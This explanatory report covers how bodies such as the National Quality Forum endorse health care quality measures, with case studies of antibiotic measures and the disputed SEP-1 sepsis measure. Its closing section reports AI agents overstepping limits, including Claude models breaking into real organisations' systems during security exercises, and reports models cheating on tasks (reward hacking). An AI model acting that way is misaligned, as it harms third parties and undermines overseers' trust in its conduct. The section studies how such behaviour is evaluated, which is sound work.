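Even a strong correlation may have another explanation. Large teaching hospitals might give the drug quickly and also have better rehabilitation, so the drug's timing might have little to do with the lower rate of disability. Geppert and Pickering therefore treat validity as an argument in which the steward explains why the measure works and for whom, presents evidence, and rules out rival explanations, such as chance or differences in how hospitals detect the outcome. They regard expert opinion and statistical tests as different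 evidence for the same claim, not as different types of validity.

The Forum accepted expert judgement alone for most new measures. The exceptions were electronic measures, which draw on digital patient records, and measures based on patient questionnaires, which needed tests of both the data and the scores. At maintenance reviews the Forum expected tests of all measures, but a committee could accept a justification for not having them. An endorsed measure could therefore affect hospitals' pay for several years before anyone had tested whether its scores tracked quality.

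The evidence also has to match the level at which people will use the measure. The Forum required separate tests for hospitals and for individual doctors if a measure was meant to score both. NAACOS objects that Battelle's draft guidebook for the Medicare review automatically rates endorsed measures as "met" on certain criteria, even if the tests covered a different setting from the one where Medicare would use them.

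### Exclusions, risk adjustment and missing data

A measure can be unfair to some hospitals because of which patients it counts. The Forum accepted an exclusion if it was supported by clinical evidence and applied often enough to matter. A steward could show that an exclusion mattered by calculating scores with and without the excluded patients. The Forum was wary of excluding patients who refuse treatment, because a refusal may depend on how well the staff explained the options. If a measure excluded these patients, its results had to show the effect of their refusals.

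Outcome measures usually need risk adjustment, which uses a statistical model to allow for how sick each hospital's patients were. The model may use only factors that were present when care began, such as age or existing heart disease. It can't adjust for an infection caught in hospital, since the hospital may have caused it. The steward also has to show that the model predicts higher risks for the patients who go on to do badly, and that its predicted rates match the actual ones. The measure should adjust for known risk factors instead of excluding patients who have them.

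Poverty is a harder case. Poor patients may do worse after leaving hospital for reasons the hospital can't control, so a measure that ignores poverty can penalise hospitals that serve them. But adjusting for it can hide worse care. The Forum used to prohibit adjustment for social factors. It suspended the ban for a two-year trial, and in July 2017 its board agreed to continue the suspension.

Stewards also have to report how much data is missing and show that the gaps don't bias the scores. If staff tend to leave the time blank when treatment was slow, and the measure drops those patients, hospitals with careless records will look faster than they are.

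Finally, a difference between hospitals should be large enough to matter. With enough patients, 75% can be statistically different from 74%, but few patients would choose a hospital on that basis.

### Feasibility, use and competing measures

A feasible measure uses data that staff already record during care, preferably in electronic form. If the data aren't electronic yet, the steward needs a credible plan to make them electronic. Feasibility also depends on costs, including any licence fees for the measure or its software. The Forum examined feasibility just as closely at maintenance reviews, because problems may appear only when hospitals start collecting the data.

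The Forum expected at least one accountability programme to use a measure within three years of its first endorsement, and public reporting within six years. Before the maintenance review, providers had to see their results and have a chance to comment, and the steward had to consider their feedback.

Usability covers whether care has improved and whether the measure does more good than harm. These are arguably the most important questions about a measure, but the National Quality Forum didn't make usability a must-pass criterion. It explained that data may fail to show real improvement and that evidence of harm is often unavailable. A committee was supposed to reject a measure if it found that the harms outweighed the benefits, but the Forum didn't expect the question to arise for most measures, so in practice critics had to produce the evidence of harm.

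Battelle is stricter in one respect. According to the Partnership for Quality Measurement, a measure can lose its endorsement if it has "plateaued", meaning that providers' results no longer change significantly.

The Forum compared competing measures only after each had met the other criteria. If two measures covered the same care for the same patients, the committee chose the better one unless there was a good reason to keep both. If they shared only the type of care or only the patients, the stewards had to align their definitions or justify the differences.

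### An example: antibiotics for pneumonia

White and colleagues tested two electronic measures for adults hospitalized with uncomplicated pneumonia caught outside the hospital. The first is the share of patients who receive antibiotics for more than five days without a recorded reason. The software counts only courses of seven days or more, because half days are hard to count. The second is the share who start on broad antibiotics, aimed at two types of bacteria that ordinary treatment may miss, without a recorded risk factor for either. Lower scores are better on both measures.

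The researchers used records from two university hospitals, in Michigan and Utah, and from 109 health systems run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The chart reviews in the last two rows of the table covered 450 patients for the first measure and 540 for the second, all at the Michigan hospital.

| Test | Too long | Too broad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VA patients | 28,238 | 47,034 |
| Scores, from the lowest tenth of VA systems to the highest | 33–46% | 19–33% |
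| Reliability with the median number of patients | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Experts who agreed that it can tell better hospitals from worse | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| Sensitivity against chart review | 96% | 96% |
| Specificity against chart review | 92–93% | 92–93% |

Even the best VA systems gave a third of these patients antibiotics for too long, so there is a clear performance gap. An earlier study of several hospitals found that each excess day raised the odds of a side effect by about 3%, which is some evidence that the gap matters.

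The scores also look reliable enough. Even the least reliable tenth of VA systems averaged about 0.63 on both measures, just above Battelle's threshold. But the paper's figures differ by method, and its abstract gives medians of 0.93 and 0.91. The paper also says that 19 patients are enough for a reliability of 0.70 on the first measure, which doesn't fit the table's figure of 0.80 for 49 patients. By the formula above, a hospital would need about 29 patients to reach 0.70, and 19 would give only about 0.61. The mismatch wouldn't disqualify the measure, but it matters when deciding which small hospitals to leave out.

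The evidence on validity is more mixed. The first measure is supposed to exclude patients who are still unstable on the fifth day, because they may need longer treatment. Clinical guidelines judge stability by temperature, pulse, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, but the researchers used just temperature and blood pressure, which hospitals can extract more easily. With only those two signs, the software found 27 of the 93 unstable patients that chart reviewers had identified.

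The researchers kept the simpler definition because it hardly changed the result. In a larger set of Michigan records, 54.5% of patients had excess treatment under the simple definition and 53.7% under the full one, and Michigan stayed in the same tenth of the ranking. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether an error matters. But the simple definition might raise the rate more at a hospital with more patients who recover slowly, and the researchers had chart reviews only for Michigan.

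They also tested whether VA systems that did well on one measure did well on the other. The correlation was 0.3, so one score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. This is weak evidence of validity, because both scores come from the same kind of records and neither measures whether patients recovered. Better evidence comes from 41 Michigan hospitals, where earlier versions of the measures helped reduce antibiotic overuse and the harm it caused. Staff compiled the data for those versions by hand from patients' charts.

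The second measure was originally also going to count patients who received too little treatment, but seven of the eight experts consulted recommended leaving them out to simplify it. As a result, a hospital can score well while undertreating some patients, and White and colleagues suggest using the measures alongside others, such as deaths and readmissions.

Battelle's committee endorsed both measures with conditions. Before the maintenance review, the researchers plan to look for ways to simplify them, such as cutting exclusions. They also want the measures tested in other record systems and in smaller hospitals, some of which may have to keep reviewing charts by hand.

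### When AI produces the score

Much of what reviewers would like to measure is in doctors' notes, which ordinary software can't easily use. The National Quality Forum's *Quality Measures Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) Methods* (2025) is draft guidance on measures that use AI to extract or calculate part of the score. The Forum no longer endorses measures for the government, so the guidance is mainly for organisations that run payment and reporting programmes. The main example in the guidance is a measure of delays in diagnosing blood clots in veins. The measure uses software with fixed language rules to search notes for early symptoms.

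The usual criteria still apply, but the Forum wants developers to complete a standard label for the AI part of the measure. On it, they explain what the AI does, why ordinary data wouldn't be enough and which version the measure uses. They also describe the data behind the model, including which patients and hospitals they left out, and how missing data might affect the results. Developers have to test the model on data that weren't used to build it, since a model can look more accurate than it is on notes it has already learned from.

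Developers should also report accuracy separately for different groups of patients. A model trained mostly on the notes of well-insured patients might miss symptoms in people whose care is spread across several clinics. The Forum's expert panel accepted that some groups will be too small for a trustworthy result.

Under the draft, developers should also make measures hard to game. A hospital that learned which phrases the software counts as symptoms of a clot could encourage doctors to use other words.

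Testing continues after an organisation adopts the measure. The organisation should set a minimum standard of accuracy, and each hospital should check the AI on its own patients and adjust it to local records if necessary. If the AI changes significantly, the measure may return to an earlier stage of testing.

Local tuning could make the AI more accurate, but the Forum recognises that it could also make hospitals' scores harder to compare. Suppose the software finds 95% of symptoms at one hospital and 80% at another, year after year. The reliability formula would treat this steady gap as a real difference between the hospitals, so reliability could rise while validity fell. Detecting the error would require checking the software's results against the notes.

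Reviewers may also be unable to see how the AI works. They normally have the complete specification of a measure, including every variable in its risk adjustment, but a commercial language model may be a "black box" even to the measure's developer. The panel discussed whether developers should share their code and whether an independent evaluator should test the AI, but made no formal recommendation on either. It also did not settle whether hospitals should be allowed to choose their own AI method. If they were, a hospital might try several models that all met the minimum standard and report the best score.

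## Whether endorsement selects better measures: the evidence and the sepsis dispute

A review body can have sensible criteria and still endorse bad measures. Having another group judge the same measures is one way to check. In 2018 the American College of Physicians, a society of internal medicine doctors, did this for measures Medicare used to adjust doctors' pay.

### A second opinion on 86 measures

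*Time out* (MacLean, Kerr and Qaseem, 2018) describes how a College committee rated 86 measures that apply to general internists outside hospitals. The committee considered each measure's importance, clinical evidence, specifications and feasibility, and whether it would encourage appropriate care. It rated 32 measures (37%) as valid, 30 (35%) as not valid and 24 (28%) as uncertain.

Of the 30 invalid measures, 19 lacked sufficient evidence, according to the American College of Physicians' *ACP calls for a 'time out' to assess and revise approach* (2018). Another typical fault was vague exclusions, which meant a doctor could lose marks for withholding a treatment from a patient it wouldn't help.

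MDedge's *Doctors call for a pause to rethink MIPS measures* reports how the ratings differed between groups of measures. The "Uncertain" share in the table is the remainder after the other ratings.

| Group | Valid | Not valid | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsed by the National Quality Forum | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Not endorsed | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| Developed by NCQA, the accreditor of health plans | 59% | 7% | 34% |

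Endorsement was therefore informative. The College considered about half of the unendorsed measures invalid, compared with about one in five of the endorsed measures. But it found fewer than half of the endorsed measures valid.

The percentages imply that the endorsed and unendorsed groups had only about 40 measures each. The 21-point difference in the share rated valid has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true difference could be very small. The 27-point difference in the share rated not valid is less likely to be due to chance.

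Even if the difference is real, endorsement may not have caused it, because stewards choose whether to apply. A steward with a good measure and money to test it has more reason to apply than one with a weak measure. If only stewards with good measures had applied, endorsed measures would have done better even if the Forum had approved every application without reading it. NCQA's results suggest that the developer's skill matters a lot. If many of NCQA's measures were also endorsed, they may account for part of the endorsed group's advantage.

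All 86 measures in the study were already in Medicare's programmes, so it excludes any that CMS left out because the Forum had refused to endorse them. The study could therefore underestimate how many bad measures the Forum kept out.

The College and the Forum also used similar criteria, such as evidence and feasibility, so they would tend to agree even if both were poor judges of which measures help patients. Some of their disagreements may reflect only different standards. The College noted that leading organisations reach inconsistent judgements about the same measures.

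The College has a stake in the ratings too. Its members are among the doctors whom these measures score, and it says that practices spend about $40,000 per physician each year on reporting. That is a reason to expect harsh ratings. But if the College was equally harsh on every measure, the gap between endorsed and unendorsed measures would remain. It would be a more serious problem if raters knew which measures the Forum had endorsed and rated those more leniently.

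A better study would have experts rate measures before submission, without knowing who made them, and then compare measures that narrowly passed the vote with those that narrowly failed. It would also check whether the committee's conditions led to improvements. The College's study supports the weaker conclusion that endorsed measures were better on average but many were still poor.

### What a 92% pass rate means

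Battelle's committees refuse few of the measures they vote on. According to CMS, stewards submitted 92 measures in fiscal year 2025 and the committees reviewed 59. They endorsed 21, endorsed 33 with conditions, and denied or removed endorsement for five. Overall, 92% of the reviewed measures passed, but only 36% passed without conditions.

Critics could take this as evidence of a weak filter. The National Quality Forum's committees could be just as generous. The Forum's *Voting Memo* (2017) reports that its infectious disease committee reviewed nine measures that year and recommended all nine.

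The charitable explanation for the high pass rate is that weak measures never reach a vote, because testing is expensive, the criteria are public, and Battelle's staff offer advice before the full submission is due. Renewals should also raise the pass rate, since those measures have already passed at least once.

The pass rate limits how much the final vote can achieve, though it can't show which explanation is right. A committee that turns down five measures out of 59 has stopped at most five bad ones. The College found that roughly a fifth of endorsed measures were invalid. If the same share of the 59 were invalid, about 12 bad measures would have reached the vote and at least seven would have passed. Most of the benefit of endorsement would then have to come from discouraging weak applications or from the conditions. Conditions might be effective, since the committees wanted something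 fixed in most of the measures they passed, but a steward may have five years to fix it.

CMS does not explain why committees did not review 33 of the 92 measures that stewards submitted. Stewards may have withdrawn some after reading the staff's preliminary assessment, and other submissions may have been incomplete or postponed. The approval rate is 92% if all 33 were postponed, but only 59% (54 of 92) if stewards withdrew all 33 because they expected rejection. CMS could largely settle the question by publishing the reasons.

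### Why so many endorsements lapse

In *Landscape of Consensus-Based Entity-Endorsed Perioperative Quality Measures*, Harris, Davis-Lopez and colleagues (2025) catalogued 172 measures of care before, during and after surgery that had been endorsed at some point. Of these, 93 had lost their endorsement, leaving only 79 still endorsed.

Not all of the 93 failed a maintenance review. Stewards had stopped submitting at least 24 of them, including safety indicators from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Harris and colleagues do not say how many of the other 69 failed a review.

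The pattern predates Battelle's contract. Theis, Mkuu and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningfulness, feasibility, and usability of quality-of-care measures for maternal and infant health*, examined 88 measures they had identified in 2020. The Forum endorsed 23% of the measures and had withdrawn its endorsement from 49%. Only 40% had public results from tests of reliability and validity.

A hospital that finds a measure whose endorsement has lapsed can't tell whether reviewers found a flaw or the steward stopped applying to renew it. Harris and colleagues say this makes it hard to know which old measures can still be trusted in large accountability programmes.

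Their catalogue also shows how much endorsement depends on who applies. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons owns 33 of the 79 endorsed measures. Heart and chest surgery has 40 endorsed measures and general surgery has two, which probably reflects the Society's enthusiasm more than where patients most need protection. This is another reason to suspect that self-selection explains part of the College's results.

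### What the sepsis measure requires

The longest dispute over an endorsed measure concerns sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States. The measure, known as SEP-1 or number 0500, is the share of patients with severe sepsis who receive every applicable step in a "bundle" of treatments. It belongs to Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit.

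The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet* for the 2021 review sets out the steps and the evidence for each. The evidence ratings come from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2016 guidelines, on which the steward based the measure.

| Step | Deadline | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and repeat if high | 3 hours, then 6 | Low |
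| Take blood cultures before giving antibiotics | 3 hours | Not rated ("best practice") |
| Give broad-spectrum antibiotics | 3 hours | Moderate |
| Give 30 ml of fluid per kg of body weight, for low blood pressure or shock | 3 hours | Low |
| Give drugs to raise blood pressure if fluid isn't enough | 6 hours | Moderate |
| Re-examine the patient's fluid levels and circulation, in the sickest cases | 6 hours | Not rated ("best practice") |

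SEP-1 is scored all-or-nothing, so a hospital that completes every other step but doesn't repeat the lactate test gets the same result for that patient as one that gives no antibiotics. The steward defends this design by arguing that the steps depend on one another and work as a single strategy.

Doctors disagree most about the antibiotics and the fluid. Quick antibiotics can save someone with sepsis, but many patients who look septic turn out to have something else. An 80 kg patient has to receive 2.4 litres of fluid, which can be dangerous for someone with heart failure.

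### From the first endorsement to the 2017 renewal

Sources disagree about when the National Quality Forum first endorsed SEP-1. Its *Appeals Board Web Meeting* (2022), the official record of the last appeal, dates the first endorsement to 2008 and lists renewals in 2013, 2017 and 2021. MDedge also reports that the Forum adopted a sepsis bundle in 2008. *National Quality Forum rejects appeal on sepsis measure* (2022), from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, gives 2013, which appears to be the date of the first renewal. The worksheet gives June 2012.

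That renewal led to an appeal. At the time, the bundle required doctors to guide treatment with a central venous catheter, a tube inserted into a large vein. Critics objected to this requirement and to how staff identified patients from billing codes after discharge. A reviewer reading the record later can choose a starting time for sepsis that wasn't apparent to the treating doctors. The Forum's board upheld the endorsement but recommended an early review once new evidence appeared.

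Three large randomised trials, ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe, published in 2014 and 2015, found no survival benefit from treatment protocols built around such catheters. The Forum's patient safety committee reviewed the measure in 2015, and the steward agreed to allow non-invasive ways of checking the patient. CMS began to require hospitals to report SEP-1 that October.

Endorsement was at its most useful here, because critics raised an objection, trials supported the objection, and the steward changed the measure before it became a national requirement. But the trials had tested only part of the bundle, and the Forum renewed the endorsement without comparable trials of the whole bundle.

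In 2017 the infectious disease committee voted 10 to 4 to renew endorsement, according to the National Quality Forum's *CSAC Memo* (2017). That 71% majority was enough for the Forum but would fall short of Battelle's 75% threshold. The committee also voted 11 to 5 for a measure of deaths from sepsis and 12 to 0 for each of two measures of HIV treatment. All four votes led to the same recommendation.

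### Objections from doctors

The American College of Physicians reviewed SEP-1 separately from the 86 measures and declined to support it, giving its reasons in *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2018). The College agreed that doctors need to recognise sepsis early, but objected that SEP-1 leaves no room for clinical judgement. When a patient is less severely ill and may not have an infection, doctors often have time to run more tests, but a fixed deadline encourages them to give antibiotics anyway. The College also found mixed evidence for giving every patient the same amount of fluid.

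It wanted researchers to look for harm after the measure came into use, as they had with an earlier measure of antibiotic treatment. The College said there was no literature on SEP-1's unintended consequences, so neither side could say how many patients received unnecessary antibiotics because of the measure.

The Infectious Diseases Society of America published its own objections to SEP-1 in 2020 and recommended changes. It was concerned about overdiagnosis of sepsis, overuse of antibiotics and the spread of resistant bacteria. These harms affect people the measure doesn't count, such as a later patient with a resistant infection, so they wouldn't appear in a hospital's score even if every record were accurate.

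### The 2021 renewal

The Forum's staff gave SEP-1 a preliminary rating of "moderate" for evidence and "high" for the gap in performance. In the third quarter of 2018, 3,222 hospitals averaged 58% on the measure, with a standard deviation of 22 points, and the bottom tenth scored 29% or less.

These scores are probably quite reliable. Hospitals average about 36 cases each, so chance would produce an error of about 8 points. By the formula in the previous section, the score of a hospital that size would have a reliability above 0.8. The main dispute about SEP-1 is therefore over its validity, particularly whether hospitals that more often follow the bundle save more lives.

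The worksheet gave the committee little reason to spend long on that question. It described the steward's evidence as stronger than at the previous review and included a question on whether members agreed that they didn't need to discuss or vote on it again. Skipping those steps makes sense for an uncontroversial measure, but medical societies were already publishing objections to this one. In written comments, some members called the evidence strong, while others agreed that it was "moderate".

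The patient safety committee recommended renewal. The Forum's approval committee agreed unanimously in December 2021.

Six medical societies then appealed, including those for emergency physicians, infectious disease specialists and hospital doctors. In their *Appeal Request* (2022), they complained that the Forum had excluded two leading experts on SEP-1 from the discussion and vote. They also accused the stewards and CMS of repeatedly interrupting the committee and redirecting the discussion. The societies considered it unfair to exclude the two experts while the stewards took part, because the stewards had much more at stake.

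ACDIS reported that the Forum had excluded three members and allowed several others who were directly involved with the steward to take part. The appeal letter and the Forum's record both give the number of excluded members as two. Neither mentions voters with ties to the steward, but both describe steward representatives who attended to answer questions and, according to the societies, went well beyond that role.

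The two experts had published technical criticisms of SEP-1 and suggested changes. Sean Townsend, speaking for the developer, said that they had also worked with the developer and that the Forum's policy required them to step aside. If so, the Forum applied its rule correctly, but the rule had a poor effect. People who study a measure closely tend to form opinions about it and publish them. Excluding them makes the committee more neutral but less able to challenge the steward, who knows the measure well. The Forum could have let the two experts present their evidence without voting, much as the steward did.

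### How the appeal failed

The Forum's appeals board met on 29 April 2022. It could consider overturning the endorsement only if it first found a procedural error, or new evidence unavailable at the time of the decision, that was reasonably likely to affect the outcome.

Michael Klompas, an infection specialist who spoke for the societies, described three studies of hospitals after they adopted SEP-1. He said doctors ordered more lactate tests or prescribed more broad-spectrum antibiotics, but deaths did not fall. Townsend replied that the societies' letter hadn't cited the studies. The letter's new evidence was a revision of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, published in early October 2021, which downgraded the evidence for several parts of the bundle. According to Townsend, the patient safety committee had discussed the revision that month and voted against reopening the measure.

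Forum staff told the board to consider only what was in the letter. All five members voted no on both questions, and the appeal ended without public comments.

The societies were partly to blame. One of the three studies came out on 20 December 2021, after the approval committee's decision but two weeks before the letter, so they could have cited it as new evidence. Staff had also explained that published evidence could count as unavailable if the decision-makers hadn't considered it. A better letter might at least have led to a full hearing.

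The appeals board did not decide whether SEP-1 saves lives. In *NQF Releases Statement Detailing Appeals Board Decision on SEP-1 Endorsement Status* (2022), the National Quality Forum called the appeal its first in seven years and evidence of the value of a robust process. It also promised to review its procedures in light of the complaints.

### The case for SEP-1

Supporters of SEP-1 include patient groups that have seen the harm done when hospitals miss sepsis. In 2012 Rory Staunton, a healthy 12-year-old, died of septic shock in New York, and his case drew public attention to late treatment. The Sepsis Alliance's *A Decision on SEP-1* (2022) argues that a standard process for every patient keeps staff alert to sepsis and helps close gaps between races, regions and insurance types. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine also supported renewal in its comments to the Forum, reproduced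 in *Dear Members of the NQF Patient Safety Committee* (2021).

Their best evidence is a study, led by Townsend, of about 246,000 Medicare patients. It matched patients who received the full bundle with similar patients who didn't, and found 5.7 fewer deaths per 100 among those who did. If the bundle caused the whole difference, it would save one life for every 18 patients who received it, which would easily justify many unnecessary lactate tests.

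Townsend also had a reasonable answer to studies that found no fall in deaths after 2015. If few hospitals followed the bundle, a national policy could have little effect even if the bundle worked. For example, if the policy raised the share of patients who received the full bundle by 20 percentage points, and the bundle saved 5.7 lives per 100 patients treated, the overall death rate would drop by only about 1.1 points. One of the studies Klompas cited covered 11 hospitals and estimated a change of 0.1 points, with a margin of about one point either way, so it was barely precise enough to detect such a drop.

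### What the later studies found

Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed the research on the whole bundle and found 17 studies, all observational. Twelve compared patients or hospitals by compliance, and five of these found a benefit in at least one group. The other five compared deaths before and after the introduction of SEP-1. Only one found an improvement, and it didn't adjust for any existing decline in deaths.

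The favourable studies differ on which patients benefit. In one, compliance was associated with fewer deaths only among patients without septic shock, a condition in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Another found a benefit only in patients with shock.

Ford and colleagues judged that none of the 17 studies had a low risk of bias. They rated the evidence "low" under the Forum's own criteria, though the Forum's staff had rated it "moderate" in 2021. The ratings probably differ mainly because the staff relied largely on guidelines for the separate steps, while Ford and colleagues looked for evidence that the complete bundle reduces deaths. Evidence on the complete bundle seems more relevant, since SEP-1 gives credit only for completing all of it.

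The review includes Townsend's study and a study of about 253,000 Medicare patients at 537 hospitals. The second compared hospitals and found no link between a hospital's compliance and its patients' deaths. This result matters more for accountability, because Medicare pays hospitals according to their scores. A bundle could help individual patients and still be a poor way to identify the best hospitals.

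In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025) investigated why compliance might appear to save lives. Clinicians read the full records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. They looked for complications that billing data usually miss, such as confusion, a second acute illness or the need for an urgent procedure. These make it harder to complete the bundle on time, and many also make death more likely.

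Of the patients who received the bundle, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the others. The researchers then adjusted for more and more differences between the groups. An odds ratio below 1 means that receiving the bundle was associated with lower odds of death.

| Adjusted for | Odds ratio for death |
| --- | --- |
| No patient characteristics | 0.60 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 |
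| Also the source of infection | 0.71 |
| Also severity of illness | 0.86 |
| Also the complications found in the records | 1.08 |

The apparent benefit disappeared. (The raw death rates give an odds ratio of about 0.71, which probably differs from the study's 0.60 because the study's models allow for differences between the four hospitals.) But the final estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.91, so the bundle could still prevent many deaths or do serious harm. The study does show that comparisons based on billing data are likely to make SEP-1 look better than it is. Townsend's large sample doesn't remove this bias, because adding patients reduces only chance error.

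The study also recorded the first step that each non-compliant patient missed. For 129 of the 255, about half, it was either the full amount of fluid or the repeat lactate test, and for 42 it was timely antibiotics. The 2016 guidelines had only low-quality evidence for the fluid and lactate steps, so SEP-1 often separates hospitals by steps that may not matter much.

Leading researchers on both sides are parties to the dispute. Townsend represented the developer, Klompas co-wrote the 590-patient study, and Chanu Rhee was first author of both that study and the Infectious Diseases Society's 2020 position paper. A randomised comparison would be more persuasive than another study by either side. When CMS introduced SEP-1 nationally in 2015, it could have started with hospitals chosen by lot and used the rest as a control group.

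### More money on the same measure

Until recently, hospitals only had to report their SEP-1 scores. Healio's *Q&A* (2023) reported CMS's plan to make payment depend on the score itself, a change that took effect in fiscal year 2026. In October 2023 the Infectious Diseases Society and five other organisations called on CMS to retire SEP-1 and measure patients' outcomes instead.

CMS kept SEP-1 in the hospital payment programme, where it is one of six safety measures and will remain through fiscal year 2032, according to the *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, an association of health care finance managers. Under the rule for fiscal year 2027, hospitals in the programme contribute 2% of their base Medicare payments to a pool of about $1.9 billion and get back more or less than they put in, depending on their scores.

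HFMA lists SEP-1 as number 0500 in a column for the identifiers of endorsed measures, which suggests that it is still endorsed. But the identifier doesn't show that SEP-1 has passed another review since 2021. The Forum's contract ended before the next review, which it had scheduled for 2024.

The same rule adds a measure of how many sepsis patients return to hospital within 30 days, and this measure will affect payments from fiscal year 2030. It tracks an outcome, as SEP-1's critics wanted, but it covers only patients who leave hospital alive, so it can't show whether the bundle prevents deaths in hospital.

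### What people infer from the label

False assurance is mistaken confidence gained from an official approval. CMS tells Congress that its endorsement process is the "gold standard" and demonstrates that a measure is "scientifically sound, feasible and impactful". A hospital executive who read this about SEP-1 wouldn't learn that two of its steps rested on low-quality evidence, or that four of 14 committee members voted against it in 2017.

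Every endorsed measure gets the same label, which hides this information. The HIV measures that passed 12 to 0 and the sepsis measure that passed 10 to 4 were all labeled "endorsed". Battelle's conditional endorsements are an improvement because users at least learn that the committee wanted something fixed.

People can also misunderstand what a review body has decided. On the day the 2022 appeal failed, the Sepsis Alliance praised the board and said SEP-1 "has been saving lives and limbs" since its first endorsement. The board had ruled only that the appeal didn't qualify for a full hearing. Someone who heard the news from the Alliance could reasonably have thought that experts had weighed the evidence on survival and found in SEP-1's favour.

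People who trust a measure then tend to trust the hospitals that score well on it. Bean (2026), in *25 hospitals with the highest SEP-1 scores*, lists those that scored at least 95 and points out that the scores don't measure whether patients survived or recovered. A hospital advertising its place on the list has less reason to mention this, and a patient who sees "top 25 for sepsis care" will probably assume that fewer people die there.

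An endorsement can also outlast the circumstances in which the committee gave it. When the Forum renewed SEP-1 in 2021, a low score could embarrass a hospital but didn't reduce its Medicare payments. CMS later tied Medicare payments to the score and could rely on the existing endorsement, because the Forum endorsed measures for accountability in general. But the payment rule gives hospitals a stronger reason to treat doubtful cases as sepsis, the harm that infectious disease specialists had warned about.

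The case against endorsement shouldn't be overstated. CMS might well have required some sepsis measure without the Forum, and the 2015 review removed a requirement that trials had undermined. The College also found far fewer invalid measures among endorsed ones, so the label is informative. It does harm when people treat this modest information as proof and stop checking the evidence themselves. If a CMS committee does so, a mistake by the endorsing body can become national policy.

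A more informative label would state the permitted use, the vote, the quality of the evidence and the date of the last full review. For SEP-1 in 2017, it might have read, "Endorsed 10 to 4 for reporting by hospitals; no randomised evidence that the full bundle reduces deaths." Hospitals and patients could then have judged how much to rely on the measure.

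## AI safety evaluations held to the same criteria

A committee that reads a steward's submission can notice some faults in a measure, such as a missing margin of error. It will overlook faults the steward doesn't know about, such as a test computer with the wrong network settings, because the submission won't mention them. How much endorsement could improve AI safety evaluations depends largely on which kind of fault is more common.

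Reviewers could find many faults by reading the paper that describes an evaluation. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences for those that introduced a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 445 that qualified.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
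| --- | --- |
| A definition of the construct | 78% |
| Some argument or evidence for validity | 53% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| An estimate of uncertainty or a statistical test | 16% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

A committee would notice all of these gaps in a written submission. Theis and colleagues found public test results for only 40% of the maternal and infant measures they examined, so health care isn't obviously better on validity. But Bean and colleagues used a lenient standard, which a paper could meet by arguing that its tasks resemble real work.

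Experts also sometimes disagree about what they have read. Two reviewers separately assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. That much disagreement could easily decide a close committee vote.

The survey covers conference papers up to 2024, and only 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. It leaves out companies' in-house tests, including many that they use to decide releases. These in-house tests may be better, because companies have more money to spend on them, or worse, because no conference reviewer has read them.

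### Importance: evidence that cheating matters

The steward of a hospital measure has to provide evidence linking it to better health. A test of cheating needs similar evidence that cheating matters outside the test. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the usual argument that a model that cheats when little is at stake will cause worse trouble when the stakes are higher.

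Anthropic's assessment of four security incidents from 2026 provides some experimental evidence for this. Anthropic researchers built a simplified simulation of the break-in that had led OpenAI to create its honeypot test. None of the eight production Claude models they tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs (margin of error roughly 26% to 52%).

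Anthropic chose which model to train this way, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the sepsis studies, in which patients with complications were less likely to receive the full bundle. But the break-ins were deliberately simple, and few commercial models cheat as readily as one trained to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model with a cheating rate of 8% is more dangerous than one with a rate of 4%.

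In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety scores that includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The scores on this test range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

A committee might still ask whether cheating is the best thing to measure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, sorted by type by an AI classifier. Only 6% concern "reward hacking", the technical name for this kind of cheating, while 17% concern destructive actions and 43% concern "overeagerness". Nobody has verified the complaints, and users may not notice when an agent cheats well. Still, the National Quality Forum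 told stewards to measure the step with the strongest link to health, and a steward applying the same criterion to AI might measure overeagerness first.

Test designers have tended to measure what is easy to measure. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations covered how people interact with the system, according to figures that Weidinger and colleagues cite. A committee would spot this omission quickly, because the steward would have to explain how the score relates to people being harmed.

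### Specification: the wrong network and the missing rules

In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. An outside company had built the exercises, in which a model tries to find a secret hidden on a fictional target's computer. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but an error in setting up the test environment had given it access. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

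Reviewers would probably have caught the missing rules, because anyone who read the instructions could see they were absent. The omission is like failing to specify which patients count in a hospital measure. Reviewers would have missed the internet connection, because the submission, like the instructions, would have described an isolated system.

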